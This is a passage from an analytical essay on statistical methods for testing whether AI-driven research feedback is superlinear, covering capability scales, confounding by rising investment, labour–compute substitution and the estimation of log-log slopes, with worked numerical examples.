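where K is the compute for running AI, C is capability and γ converts better models into an equivalent number of extra copies. With C defined as exp(ECI), they derive a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 from earlier work on how developers can trade training compute against the compute for running a model. One ECI point would then be worth running 16% to 35% more copies. With K fixed, N is a power of exp(ECI), so both give the same answer about the threshold.

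The range is wide and comes from combining two older studies that used different tasks and generations of models. The formula also assumes that enough copies of a weaker model can always replace a better one. That assumption fails if research includes a task that the weaker model cannot do at all.

Capability can also be measured by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much compute is saved. This doesn't require judging how many researchers a model is worth, but the answer can depend on the size of the model. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that progress in pretraining cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models. Either series would give p = 1 if both rates stayed constant, but if the gap between them changed, one series could accelerate while the other didn't.

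The best scale depends on the purpose. The number of effective researchers is closer to what drives the feedback loop, but compute saved is easier to measure. Someone who cares about AI's effect on the economy might want a third scale, such as the value of the work AI can do.

### The product around the loop

The best reply to all these difficulties is that a tester may not need a natural scale for capability at all. In the loop that Cunningham and colleagues model, capability is only an intermediate step between algorithmic efficiency and research effort. By the chain rule, its units cancel:

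(d log R/d log C)·(d log C/d log A) = d log R/d log A

C does not appear on the right-hand side or in the strength of the whole loop, which is this elasticity times r, the returns to research.

The two separate elasticities do depend on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises exp(ECI) by about 6.5%. Suppose that a 1% rise in exp(ECI) raises research effort by 0.1%. The next table converts both elasticities to other scales, counting five ECI points as one doubling of the time horizon.

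| Scale for capability | Response of capability to 1% more efficiency | Response of research effort to 1% more capability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(ECI) | 6.5% | 0.10% | 0.65 |
| Time horizon | 0.90% | 0.72% | 0.65 |
| Raw ECI, at 160 points | 0.041% | 16% | 0.65 |

The cancellation works even for raw ECI, which gave misleading values of p, but only if both factors use the same scale. Multiplying 6.5 from the first row by 0.72 from the second would give 4.7, making the loop seem seven times as strong as it is.

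*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) shows the same cancellation on a different question, how fast a model loses demand as better ones come out. It estimates this rate by multiplying the response of demand to capability by the growth of frontier capability. Replacing the paper's own capability index with ECI raises the response from 1.85 to 2.05 but lowers frontier growth from 1.24 to 1.16 standard deviations a year, so the estimated rate rises by only 3%, from 2.27 to 2.34. This is a mild test because the two indices have a correlation of 0.95 and the paper puts both in standard deviations, which removes any difference in zero point or unit.

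The product shows only whether algorithmic efficiency, which has its own ratio scale, would accelerate. This is a narrower question than the one Jafari and colleagues ask. Whether capability would accelerate also depends on how capability responds to efficiency, and therefore on the scale used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues add a term for this, the superelasticity, which is the percentage change in that response when efficiency rises by 1%.

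*Is AI research feedback superlinear? Testing for it with capability and investment data* predicts a superelasticity close to zero for exp(ECI), because ECI has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The prediction assumes that efficiency and training compute affect capability in the same way, in which case exp(ECI) accelerates when efficiency does. With training compute fixed and ECI at 160, an elasticity of zero on raw ECI corresponds to an elasticity of one for algorithmic efficiency, and an elasticity of one on raw ECI corresponds to only 1.04. Finding p = 0 on raw ECI is therefore not evidence that the feedback is weak.

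The product is also harder to calculate than p, which requires only a single record of capability. The product requires an estimate of how research effort responds to better AI, and Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on this.

### Narrow and broad capability

AI systems have many abilities, which may improve at different rates, and changing units cannot solve this problem either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which affects economic output. Only narrow capability is part of the research loop, so algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while broad capability does not.

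Broad capability accelerates only if the total elasticity of the efficiency loop plus the superelasticity of broad capability exceeds one. Suppose the loop's elasticity is 1.2, so efficiency grows at a rising rate. If each 1% rise in efficiency also weakens the response of broad capability by 0.3%, the superelasticity is −0.3, the sum is 0.9, and the growth rate of broad capability falls. This could happen if AI learned to optimise algorithms better than people but lacked the data to learn other practical work. Conversely, with a loop elasticity of 0.9 and a superelasticity of 0.3, broad capability accelerates while efficiency growth slows.

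The division is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration would probably include other tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as much of mathematics and coding. It might also spread further, for example if narrow systems discovered algorithms that learn from far less data.

METR (2026) reports that existing systems' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceive images poorly. But domains with very different time horizons can have the same elasticity. If one time horizon is always 50 times the other, both grow by the same percentages and have the same p. METR has found similar exponential trends in several domains. Only a gap that widens at an increasing rate would be evidence of a narrow acceleration.

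The choice of index determines which kind of acceleration a test could detect. METR's time horizon is closer to a measure of narrow capability, because its main tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An elasticity above one on that series would be weak evidence of acceleration in most other work.

ECI covers a wider range of benchmarks but assumes that one number can summarise them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involves images, which they treat as weak evidence of specialisation. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its own domain. A company could therefore build a model that greatly speeds up AI research without a matching rise in its ECI. A tester who relied on ECI would underestimate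 the narrow capability that was already speeding up research, and might notice the acceleration only when later, more general models came out.

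## Separating research feedback from rising investment

Even with a good scale for capability, the historical record mixes two causes of progress: research feedback and rising investment. AI companies kept hiring researchers and buying chips while their models improved. Plotting the speed of improvement against the level of capability therefore gives a path slope, which includes the effect of rising investment. The feedback elasticity, p, is the slope the same plot would have had if investment had stayed fixed.

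### What the path slope measures

The research production function, dA/dt = R^λ·A^(1 − β), shows how far apart the two numbers can be. In logarithms it reads

log(dA/dt) = λ·log R + (1 − β)·log A

Write g_R for the growth rate of research effort and g_A for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Over a year, the right-hand side rises by λ·g_R + (1 − β)·g_A, while log A rises by g_A. The slope is the first rise divided by the second:

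path slope = 1 − β + λ·(g_R/g_A)

On a steady growth path, λ·g_R equals β·g_A, so the last term is β and the path slope is one whatever the values of λ and β. The slope is one because speed is always proportional to level under steady exponential growth. A path slope of one is therefore compatible with any amount of duplicated research and any rate at which ideas get harder to find.

Suppose λ and β are both one and AI does none of the research. The elasticity with effort fixed is then zero. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, the path slope is one. If investors then become more enthusiastic and effort grows 4.5-fold a year, the path slope rises to log 4.5/log 3, or about 1.37, without any AI feedback. With a standard error of 0.2, a tester would reject the null hypothesis and conclude that feedback is superlinear.

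The jump fades as efficiency growth catches up with effort growth. In this example the slope is 1.17 after six months, 1.08 after a year and 1.02 after two years. It stays well above one only if the growth rate of effort keeps rising. The error can also go the other way. If effort growth had slowed from tripling to doubling each year, the slope would have dropped to 0.63.

AI feedback fits into the same formula. Let X stand for the outside inputs, and suppose that 1% more efficiency raises research effort by θ%, so that R = X·A^θ. The feedback elasticity is then p = 1 − β + λ·θ, and

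path slope = p + λ·(g_X/g_A)

The second term is positive whenever outside inputs are growing, so the path slope overstates p during an investment boom. If efficiency grew at a constant rate while outside inputs were growing, the path slope was one, and p must therefore have been less than one.

The value of p depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If outside inputs and efficiency both tripled each year, p was 1 − λ, which is 0 for λ = 1 and 0.5 for λ = 0.5. But the estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all stages of training together. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while outside inputs tripled, p was 0.52 for λ = 1 and 0.76 for λ = 0.5. These values also apply only to the years in the data. If AI has since taken over more of the research, both θ and p have risen.

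### Controlling for investment in a regression

The usual remedy is to regress the logarithm of the speed on the logarithms of the level, compute, staff and spending. The coefficient on the level then estimates how the speed differs between dates with the same investment but different levels of efficiency.

We can separate the effects of effort and efficiency only if the data include dates when one was about the same but the other differed. When both triple every year, their logarithms are parallel straight lines. An equation with a coefficient of 0 on efficiency and 1 on effort then fits the data perfectly, but so does one with 1 on efficiency and 0 on effort, or 0.5 on each. We can estimate the sum of the two coefficients from such data, but not each one separately.

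Real series aren't perfectly correlated, so the regression gives an estimate, but an imprecise one. If the logarithms of efficiency and effort have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the efficiency coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it is about seven times as large. A standard error of 0.1 would then become 0.7, and the estimate would have to exceed about 2.2 for the test to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

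Adding more investment series often makes it harder to separate research feedback from rising investment. Spending is staff and compute multiplied by their prices, so once a regression includes staff and compute, spending adds little information except price changes. Investment that changes for reasons unrelated to AI progress would help. For example, if a factory problem delayed one company's chips by six months but not its rivals', the tester could compare companies with similar models but different amounts of compute.

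A regression can also control for too much. Research effort, R, includes the labour of AI systems, through which the feedback works. A regression that holds all of R fixed therefore leaves out the feedback and estimates only 1 − β. In the fully automated case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, p is 1.39, but the coefficient on efficiency would be −0.01.

The controls should therefore cover human staff and total compute, but not the amount of work that AI does. Suppose a company moves chips from experiments to running AI models that do research, because those models have improved at it. Its total compute is unchanged, and the shift is part of the feedback that the test is meant to measure.

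A tester can also avoid estimating every coefficient separately. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of research spending. Research effort then grows at the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their spending shares. If the company doesn't minimise costs, the shares still reflect how valuable it believes each input is. Weighting the inputs this way combines several data series into one, but subtracting the effect of investment from the path slope still requires a value for λ.

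### How fast investment has been growing

Most of the public investment series come from Epoch AI. The next table uses the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect.

| Series | Growth per year | Main weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold, 2023–2025 | Includes employees who do no research |
| AI chips, worldwide | 3.3-fold | Includes chips that serve customers |
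| Training compute of notable models | 4- to 5-fold since 2010 | Few data after 2024 |
| Revenue of AI companies | About 3-fold | Most spending comes from investors |
| Research spending of AI companies | No series over time | No suitable price index |

A change in just one of these rates can distort a test. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models. Suppose the other two thirds is compute and staff grow 2.5-fold a year. Suppose also that research compute at first grows 3.3-fold a year, like chips worldwide, but then slows to twofold. The growth of effort would fall from about 3-fold to about 2.2-fold a year. With λ = β = 1 and a steady path beforehand, the slowdown alone would reduce the path slope from 1 to 0.70, which could hide a strengthening of the feedback.

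However, the world's stock of chips and the compute used for published models are both poor proxies for research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and to models that the company never released.

The least visible input is the compute used to run AI models that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models that write code for its own staff (internal coding inference) had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any company spends on this. The 100-fold rise adds little to total research effort if the amount is still small, but if it has become large, estimates that count only staff and experimental compute understate how fast effort is growing.

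A tester could measure research effort by total spending instead of adding up the inputs, but would have to adjust for price changes. If spending triples while the average price of inputs falls by 20%, real effort grows 3.75-fold. No existing price index fits AI research, where the price of computation falls quickly and wages don't.

### When capability pays for the investment

Some of the growth in investment, which has so far been treated as a nuisance to remove from the data, is itself feedback from capability. AI companies can buy more chips partly because better models bring in more revenue and attract more investors, and those chips help produce still better models.

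Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study a model with both kinds of feedback. Research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Because several quantities now build up together, a single elasticity can't describe the loop. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for acceleration with a matrix, M, whose entries are elasticities:

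M_ij = d log(dX_i/dt) / d log X_j

Each entry M_ij is the percentage by which 1% more of quantity j raises the speed at which quantity i accumulates. Growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of M, its overall amplification factor, is above one. At some combination of growth rates, each quantity's speed of accumulation then rises faster in percentage terms than the quantity itself, so all the growth rates increase together.

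A case with two quantities, algorithmic efficiency and compute, shows how this works. The percentages are invented.

| | Effect of 1% more efficiency | Effect of 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which efficiency improves | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Speed at which compute accumulates | 0.5% | 0.6% |

If efficiency and compute both grow by 10% a year, each speed rises by 6% + 5% = 11% a year. Growth accelerates because the speeds rise faster than the levels. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.1. If the two cross-effects were 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the speeds would rise by only 9% a year and the eigenvalue would be 0.9.

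With compute fixed, the elasticity in this example is 0.6, so research feedback alone is sublinear. But even a tester who measured that elasticity perfectly would be wrong to conclude from it that AI progress can't accelerate without outside help.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the eigenvalue condition to a sum of three channels:

core loop + y·(c_T + c_D) + y·c_A·(a_E + a_K)/β > 1

The first channel, the core loop, is the research loop described earlier. In the other two, y is the percentage by which 1% more capability raises output, either a company's revenue or the whole economy's output. In the second channel, that money goes to training compute and data, and c_T and c_D are the elasticities of capability with respect to each. In the third, it goes to compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. The elasticities of the speed of algorithmic progress with respect to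 those inputs are a_E and a_K, and c_A is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency.

Suppose the core loop has a strength of 0.6, c_T, c_A and β are all one, c_D is zero, and a_E and a_K add up to 0.5. If 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.3%, the sum is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.05, and the whole loop sustains its own acceleration. If revenue rises by only 0.2%, the sum is 0.9 and the loop doesn't sustain its acceleration.

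The formula assumes that each kind of investment rises in proportion to output. This is doubtful for AI companies today, because their money comes mostly from investors who expect future revenue. A more capable model could bring in funding before it earns anything, and funding could stop while models were still improving. Revenue growth of about threefold a year is not enough to determine y either, because customers were adopting existing models at the same time. Dividing revenue growth by capability growth would repeat the path-slope error with different data.

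The size of the economy being modelled matters too. One company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but if every company does, prices rise and each dollar buys less. Cunningham and colleagues think the company-level loop is already operating and expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, automating all software research and 5% of research tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation begins with software research fully automated, so it does not show that the present loop is above the threshold, but it suggests that modest automation outside software could matter a great deal. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

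### The total elasticity and a missing factor

Jafari and colleagues handle investment by adding its contributions to the feedback elasticity. In the notation used here, their total elasticity is

p_total = p + e_C·u_C + e_D·u_D + e_E·u_E

for compute, data and energy. Each e is the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to a resource. Each u is the elasticity of that resource with respect to capability. If 1% more compute speeds up progress by 0.5%, and 1% more capability leads to 0.4% more compute, then compute adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the total.

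The decomposition is correct if capability causes the growth in resources. But if a tester estimates each u by dividing the growth rate of the resource by the growth rate of capability, the formula reproduces the path slope. For example, compute that a company bought because interest rates fell would count as feedback.

When Jafari and colleagues turn to the economic loop, they change one of the ingredients. They replace u_C, the elasticity of compute with respect to capability, with v_C, the elasticity of compute with respect to capital. By the chain rule, the two are related by

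u_C = v_C·(d log K/d log I)

where K is capital here. The last factor, the elasticity of capital with respect to capability, is missing from their formula. They make the same substitution for data and energy.

Omitting the last factor, the response of capital to capability, can reverse the result. Suppose p = 0.7, e_C = 0.5, and 1% more capital buys 0.9% more compute. If 1% more capability attracts only 0.2% more capital, u_C is 0.18 and the total elasticity is 0.79. The formula without the last factor gives 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.15, and would do so even if capability had no effect on capital. If capital instead rose by 2% for each 1% of capability, the correct total would be 1.6, so the omission can also understate a strong loop.

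Jafari and colleagues prove that v_C cannot exceed one in the long run if equipment suppliers raise prices as orders grow and rapid construction gets steadily more expensive. This limit on what money can buy is reasonable, but it does not limit u_C, because investors may increase their funding more than proportionally when models improve.

The paper's argument that capital grows at most exponentially in the long run has a related gap. It assumes that maximum profit depends only on capital, but output in the same model also rises with capability. If capability is growing faster than exponentially, the profit a given amount of capital can earn may also be growing quickly.

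### Tests on economic data

Economists were looking for signs of an approaching singularity before AI companies published anything useful on their own research. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) built a growth model in which rapid progress in computing and AI eventually makes the whole economy accelerate, and derived several tests from it. One is that productivity growth should speed up as the singularity approaches, but the data showed it slowing down. Another is that capital's share of national income should rise if computers and software can readily replace workers. Together, the tests suggested that the singularity was not near, as Nordhaus had already concluded in a 2015 working paper.

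The capital share test has an advantage over a path slope because an investment boom can raise growth without any feedback, but doesn't automatically raise capital's share of income. That share depends on how easily capital replaces labour, so the test checks for signs of both the mechanism and the acceleration.

The results are weak evidence about AI research today because they predate the AI systems that now write most of the code at leading companies, and because they concern the whole economy. A loop confined to software research could accelerate for some time before it visibly affected national productivity. But Nordhaus's central question still applies. In the model, whether a singularity occurs depends on how well information can substitute for conventional inputs. The corresponding question in AI research is whether more labour can substitute for compute.

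### Whether AI labour can replace compute

A single measure of research effort can't separate the effects of labour and compute, because both grew over the period the historical data cover. In a research loop with fixed hardware, AI would supply more and more labour while compute stayed the same.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats labour and compute as separate inputs to research and uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how readily one replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises costs increases its compute per worker by σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one, in which case a shortage of either holds back research.

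The table shows total research effort when compute is fixed at 1 and labour grows, with equal weights on the two inputs.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

With σ = 0.5, even a million times as much labour would not quite double research effort. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for explosive growth in each case, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that compute is fixed.

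If σ is above one, growth is explosive under the familiar condition that the returns to research, r, exceed one. If σ equals one, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed one, so a weight of one third would require r to be above three. If σ is below one, compute eventually caps research effort, and growth is explosive only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

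The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, uses 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares each company's research compute per employee with its wages relative to the price of compute. The result, σ = 2.58, suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes. As the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, the companies responded by devoting a larger share of their spending to compute.

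In a second version, the input is the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because model size grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies kept paying for them, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

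Whitfill and Wu also calculate larger standard errors that allow for guesswork in the data, 0.66 for the first version and 0.42 for the second. Even with these, the first estimate is significantly above one and the second is significantly below it, so noise does not explain the disagreement. The answer depends on whether researchers need a fixed amount of compute or a fixed number of large experiments, and the data do not show which assumption is right.

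The data are also weak. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Most seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the second version appears to fit so well, with an R² of 0.98.

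Causation is also hard to establish. A company that decides to expand may bid up wages and buy compute at the same time, and this would appear in the regression as a response to prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this problem and treat both estimates with caution.

A low σ would be less of an obstacle if better algorithms also reduced the compute each experiment needs. If a doubling of efficiency let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs would grow together, and the condition would again be r > 1 whatever the value of σ. This requires that experiments can stay the same size. If they have to keep pace with the largest model, better algorithms improve the experiments and the model in equal proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments that fit on the chips stays the same. A company could still run more of them by training its largest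 model with less compute and using the compute saved for experiments, but it would give up some capability in the short run.

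## Estimating the elasticity with local log-log slopes

The tester has to estimate a path slope from dated capability measurements, which give levels but not speeds. Calculating each speed from the difference between two levels causes most of the method's statistical problems.

Estimating a slope requires at least three levels, because two levels give only one speed. Even three levels are hard to find for algorithmic efficiency. The main pretraining estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is an average growth rate of threefold a year, which cannot show whether growth was speeding up.

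Adding investment series to the regression requires much more data. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) examines 67 annual observations of US productivity and research input. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so for estimating the two exponents separately, the 67 observations are only about as informative as three uncorrelated ones. The example below therefore uses only capability data.

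### From levels to a slope

The estimator has four steps:

1. Subtract each level from the next and divide by the time between them, which gives the average speed over the interval.
2. Pair that speed with the geometric midpoint of the two levels, √(I₁·I₂), which lies halfway between them on a logarithmic axis.
3. Take the logarithms of the speeds and the midpoints.
4. Fit a weighted straight line to the points within a window of dates. Its slope is the estimate of p.

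If x is the log of a midpoint, y the log of a speed and w the point's weight, the slope is

p̂ = Σ w·(x − x̄)·(y − ȳ) / Σ w·(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are weighted averages.

Suppose half-yearly measurements give levels of 1.00, 1.30, 1.75, 2.45, 3.60 and 5.70. The level rises by 0.30 in the first half-year, so the speed is 0.60 a year, and the geometric midpoint is √1.30, or about 1.14.

| Levels | Speed per year | Midpoint | Log of midpoint | Log of speed |
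|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.30 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 0.131 | −0.511 |
| 1.30 to 1.75 | 0.90 | 1.51 | 0.411 | −0.105 |
| 1.75 to 2.45 | 1.40 | 2.07 | 0.728 | 0.336 |
| 2.45 to 3.60 | 2.30 | 2.97 | 1.089 | 0.833 |
| 3.60 to 5.70 | 4.20 | 4.53 | 1.511 | 1.435 |

With equal weights, the average log midpoint is 0.774 and the average log speed is 0.398. The slope is 1.671/1.189, or about 1.41. The fitted speed is about 0.50·I^1.41, and every speed in the table is within 1% of it.

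The choice of midpoint in step 2 matters because capability rises a lot within each interval. Under a power law with p = 2, the average speed over an interval is exactly the speed at the geometric midpoint. Under exponential growth (p = 1) with equally spaced dates, the average speed and the midpoint rise by the same factor from one interval to the next, so the slope is exactly one. The geometric midpoint is therefore a good choice for p between one and two.

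Jafari and colleagues fit the same kind of line, but they pair the speed over each interval with the level at the end of that interval. On the series above, this gives a slope of 1.31, while using the starting level gives 1.51. When growth is speeding up, later intervals cover a wider range of levels, so the ending levels are more spread out than the starting levels. The same rise in speed over a wider range gives a flatter line.

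### How differencing magnifies errors

Now suppose the tester misreads the third level as 1.84 instead of 1.75, an error of 5%. The calculated speed before it rises from 0.90 to 1.08, which is 20% too high, and the speed after it falls from 1.40 to 1.22, which is 13% too low. An error in one level changes the increments on either side in opposite directions, and the percentage error in each increment is the percentage error in the level multiplied by the ratio of the level to that increment.

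The slope falls slightly, from 1.41 to 1.37, but the points fit the line much worse. One speed is now 16% above the line and the next is 15% below it. How much uncertainty this scatter adds to the slope depends on how the errors are correlated.

The slope barely changes because the two errors are near the middle of the window and largely cancel. An error at either end has no second error to offset it, and it affects a point with more influence on the line. Overstating the first level by 5% raises the slope to 1.52, and overstating the last by 5% raises it to 1.46.

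Measuring more often doesn't solve the problem, because halving the interval shrinks the increments by about half but leaves the errors in the levels the same, so each speed becomes about twice as noisy. Engineers who track cracks in metal have the same difficulty. According to AFGROW's *Use of Data and Data Scatter*, much of the scatter in crack growth rates depends on how far the crack grows between measurements and how accurately they measure that growth.

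Volcanologists use almost the same estimator to forecast eruptions. They plot the log of a warning signal's acceleration against the log of its rate, and a slope above one implies that the rate will become infinite at a finite date. *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (Bevilacqua, Pitman et al., 2018) reports that this technique is generally less accurate than an alternative that avoids the derivative. For data from the Bezymyanny volcano, the uncertainty range included slopes below one, although typical slopes in volcanology are between 1.7 and 2.3.

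### Wide and narrow windows

A local slope uses only the data near a chosen date, so the tester can see whether p has changed. Kernel weights make the cut-off gradual. An increment at the chosen date gets the most weight, and the weight falls with distance in time, reaching zero at the edge of the window. If the weights in the example rise evenly from 1 for the oldest increment to 5 for the newest, the slope is 1.40. The weighting hardly changes the result because one power law fits the whole series.

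The next table shows what happens when windows get narrower, with equal weights inside each.

| Increments in the window | Slope, correct levels | Slope, third level misread |
|---|---|---|
| First to third | 1.42 | 1.14 |
| Second to fourth | 1.38 | 1.17 |
| Third to fifth | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| All five | 1.41 | 1.37 |

One 5% error makes the estimate of p jump from about 1.15 to 1.62 across the three narrow windows, although the true p is about 1.4 throughout. A tester using the misread series might wrongly conclude that the feedback had suddenly become stronger.

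Wider windows reduce noise quickly. If the noise in different speeds is independent, the standard error of the slope is roughly

σ / (τ·√m)

where σ is the typical size of the noise in log speed, τ is the spread of the log levels and m is the number of increments. Under steady growth, a window twice as long contains twice as many increments and twice the spread in log level. The standard error therefore falls by a factor of about 2.8.

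The drawback of a wide window is that it assumes p is constant throughout. If p rose from 0.8 to 1.4 during the window, the slope would be somewhere in between and might describe neither the start nor the end. The problem is worse if the window spans a sudden break in the data.

Estimates from narrow windows are least reliable when the process is close to the threshold, where accuracy matters most. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) simulates a process in which events trigger further events. In a weakly explosive case with a true long-run growth rate of 0.10, three fits to different parts of the same episode gave 0.41, 0.21 and 0.32. In a more strongly explosive case, where each event triggered 1.40 others on average, successive fits gave 1.37, 1.38 and 1.40. These fits estimated only a growth rate. An elasticity describes how the growth rate changes, so it is even harder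 to estimate from a short stretch of data.

### When the same error enters level and speed

Jafari and colleagues warn that measurement error causes attenuation, pulling a slope towards zero. That would be the only effect if the error affected only the level. But the tester calculates speeds from the same levels, so the direction of the bias depends on which level goes into the regression.

If the regressor is the starting level, noise that overstates it makes the regressor too high and the increment too small, which biases the slope down. If the regressor is the ending level, noise that overstates it makes both the regressor and the increment too high, which biases the slope up.

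Suppose capability grows by exactly 10% per interval, so the true elasticity is one. Suppose also that each measured level has an independent error of about 2%. With five increments, the estimated slope averages about 0.8 if each increment is paired with its starting level and about 1.2 if it is paired with its ending level.

These biases are in the opposite direction to the effect in the six-level example, where the data were accurate and using starting levels gave the higher slope. Jafari and colleagues use ending levels, so their version can understate p when the data are accurate and growth is speeding up, or overstate it when the data are noisy and growth is slow.

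The geometric midpoint does better on both counts. Suppose the errors are independent and equally large in percentage terms. The bias is then close to zero when the true elasticity is one, which corresponds to exponential growth. At other elasticities, the errors pull the estimated slope towards one. A tester would therefore tend to underestimate superlinear feedback, but would not, on average, find it where growth is exponential.

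Ecologists have often encountered these biases because they study how population growth or movement depends on population density. *Negative density-dependent dispersal in tsetse (Glossina spp)* simulates flies whose dispersal does not depend on density. Multiplying the true densities by random factors between 0.2 and 5 made dispersal appear to fall as density rose. The analysis calculated dispersal from density, so the same error entered both variables.

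### Missing logarithms and release dates

Zero and negative increments have no logarithm. Bevilacqua and colleagues note that volcanologists sometimes drop them or add a constant to make every value positive. Adding a constant to the capability index changes p, and dropping increments skews the sample by removing only periods of slow progress or decline.

In Kremer's (1993) table of world population growth, for example, the periods with zero or negative growth include those labelled with the Mongol invasions, the Black Death, and the Thirty Years' War and Ming collapse. A log-log regression without these periods would leave out the effect of those disasters on growth.

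AI capability series often have zero increments because testers usually track the highest score so far, which stays flat until a company releases a better model and then jumps. The timing of these jumps depends on marketing and safety testing as well as research.

In the six-level example, suppose the model that scores 2.45 comes out a few weeks late and misses the measurement date. The record stays at 1.75 for that half-year and rises straight to 3.60 in the next. If the tester drops the half-year with zero progress and treats the whole rise of 1.85 as half a year's progress, the slope rises from 1.41 to 1.52. If the model that scores 1.30 is late instead, the same procedure gives 0.87, so one late release can change whether the estimate is above or below one.

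A better remedy is to merge the flat interval with the next one. The rise of 1.85 then takes a full year, and the slope returns to 1.41, or to 1.40 in the other case. Erdil and colleagues consider lengthening intervals until every increment is positive, and find that this sometimes works but is "rather unprincipled". Longer intervals also hide more of the changes in research input. A tester should at least choose the merging rule before looking at the slopes.

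Record scores also retain upward errors. If noise makes one model's score too high, the record stays too high until another model beats it, and the next increment is too small. Errors in neighbouring levels are then correlated, so the geometric midpoint no longer removes the bias.

### Fitting the integrated curve

One alternative avoids speeds altogether. The power law has an exact solution for capability over time, so the tester can fit that curve directly to the levels. Epidemiologists do this with case counts. *Characterizing the Initial Phase of Epidemic Growth on some Empirical Networks* (2017) fits the logarithm of the solution by least squares, which in the notation used here is

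log I(t) = log[I(0)^(1 − p) + (1 − p)·a·t] / (1 − p)

This gives a p of about 1.40 on the six correct levels. Misreading the third level lowers p by about 0.04, the same change as in the local slope.

The method assumes that p and a are constant and that every deviation from the curve is a separate measurement error. The second assumption fits benchmark noise but not a breakthrough that permanently raises capability, which would put all later levels above the original curve. Differencing handles that case better because a permanent jump directly affects only one increment.

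A test for superlinear feedback must also allow values of p above one. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* uses the same equation for epidemics but restricts p to between zero and one, which makes sense for outbreaks that grow more slowly than exponentially.

Some fits err in the other direction by assuming a blow-up. If the tester fixes the date at which capability becomes infinite and fits a straight line to the log of capability against the log of the time remaining, any growth in capability implies p above one. Fixing the date is the more accurate technique in volcanology, but it only works after an eruption, when the date is known.

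A 1960 study of world population by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues used a similar method, but had no observed event to supply the blow-up date. Roodman (2020) suggests in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that they probably chose the date, Friday 13 November 2026, somewhat informally before fitting the rest of the curve. The curve fitted 2,000 years of data well. But Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

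### Regressing the growth rate on the level

Another approach plots the growth rate, instead of the speed, against the level. On logarithmic axes the slope is then p − 1, so the threshold for superlinearity is zero instead of one. Erdil and colleagues use the log of the ratio between successive levels as the growth rate and pair it with the starting level. On the six-level series this gives p = 1.43, which is closer to the midpoint result than the 1.51 from raw increments and starting levels.

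Their version still takes the logarithm of the growth rate, so it requires a series that always rises. They could not use it for US productivity, which fell between 1976 and 1983. Kremer's regression fits a curve to the unlogged growth rate, so it keeps the zero and negative observations. For population up to 1960, Kremer's estimate corresponds to p = 2.22.

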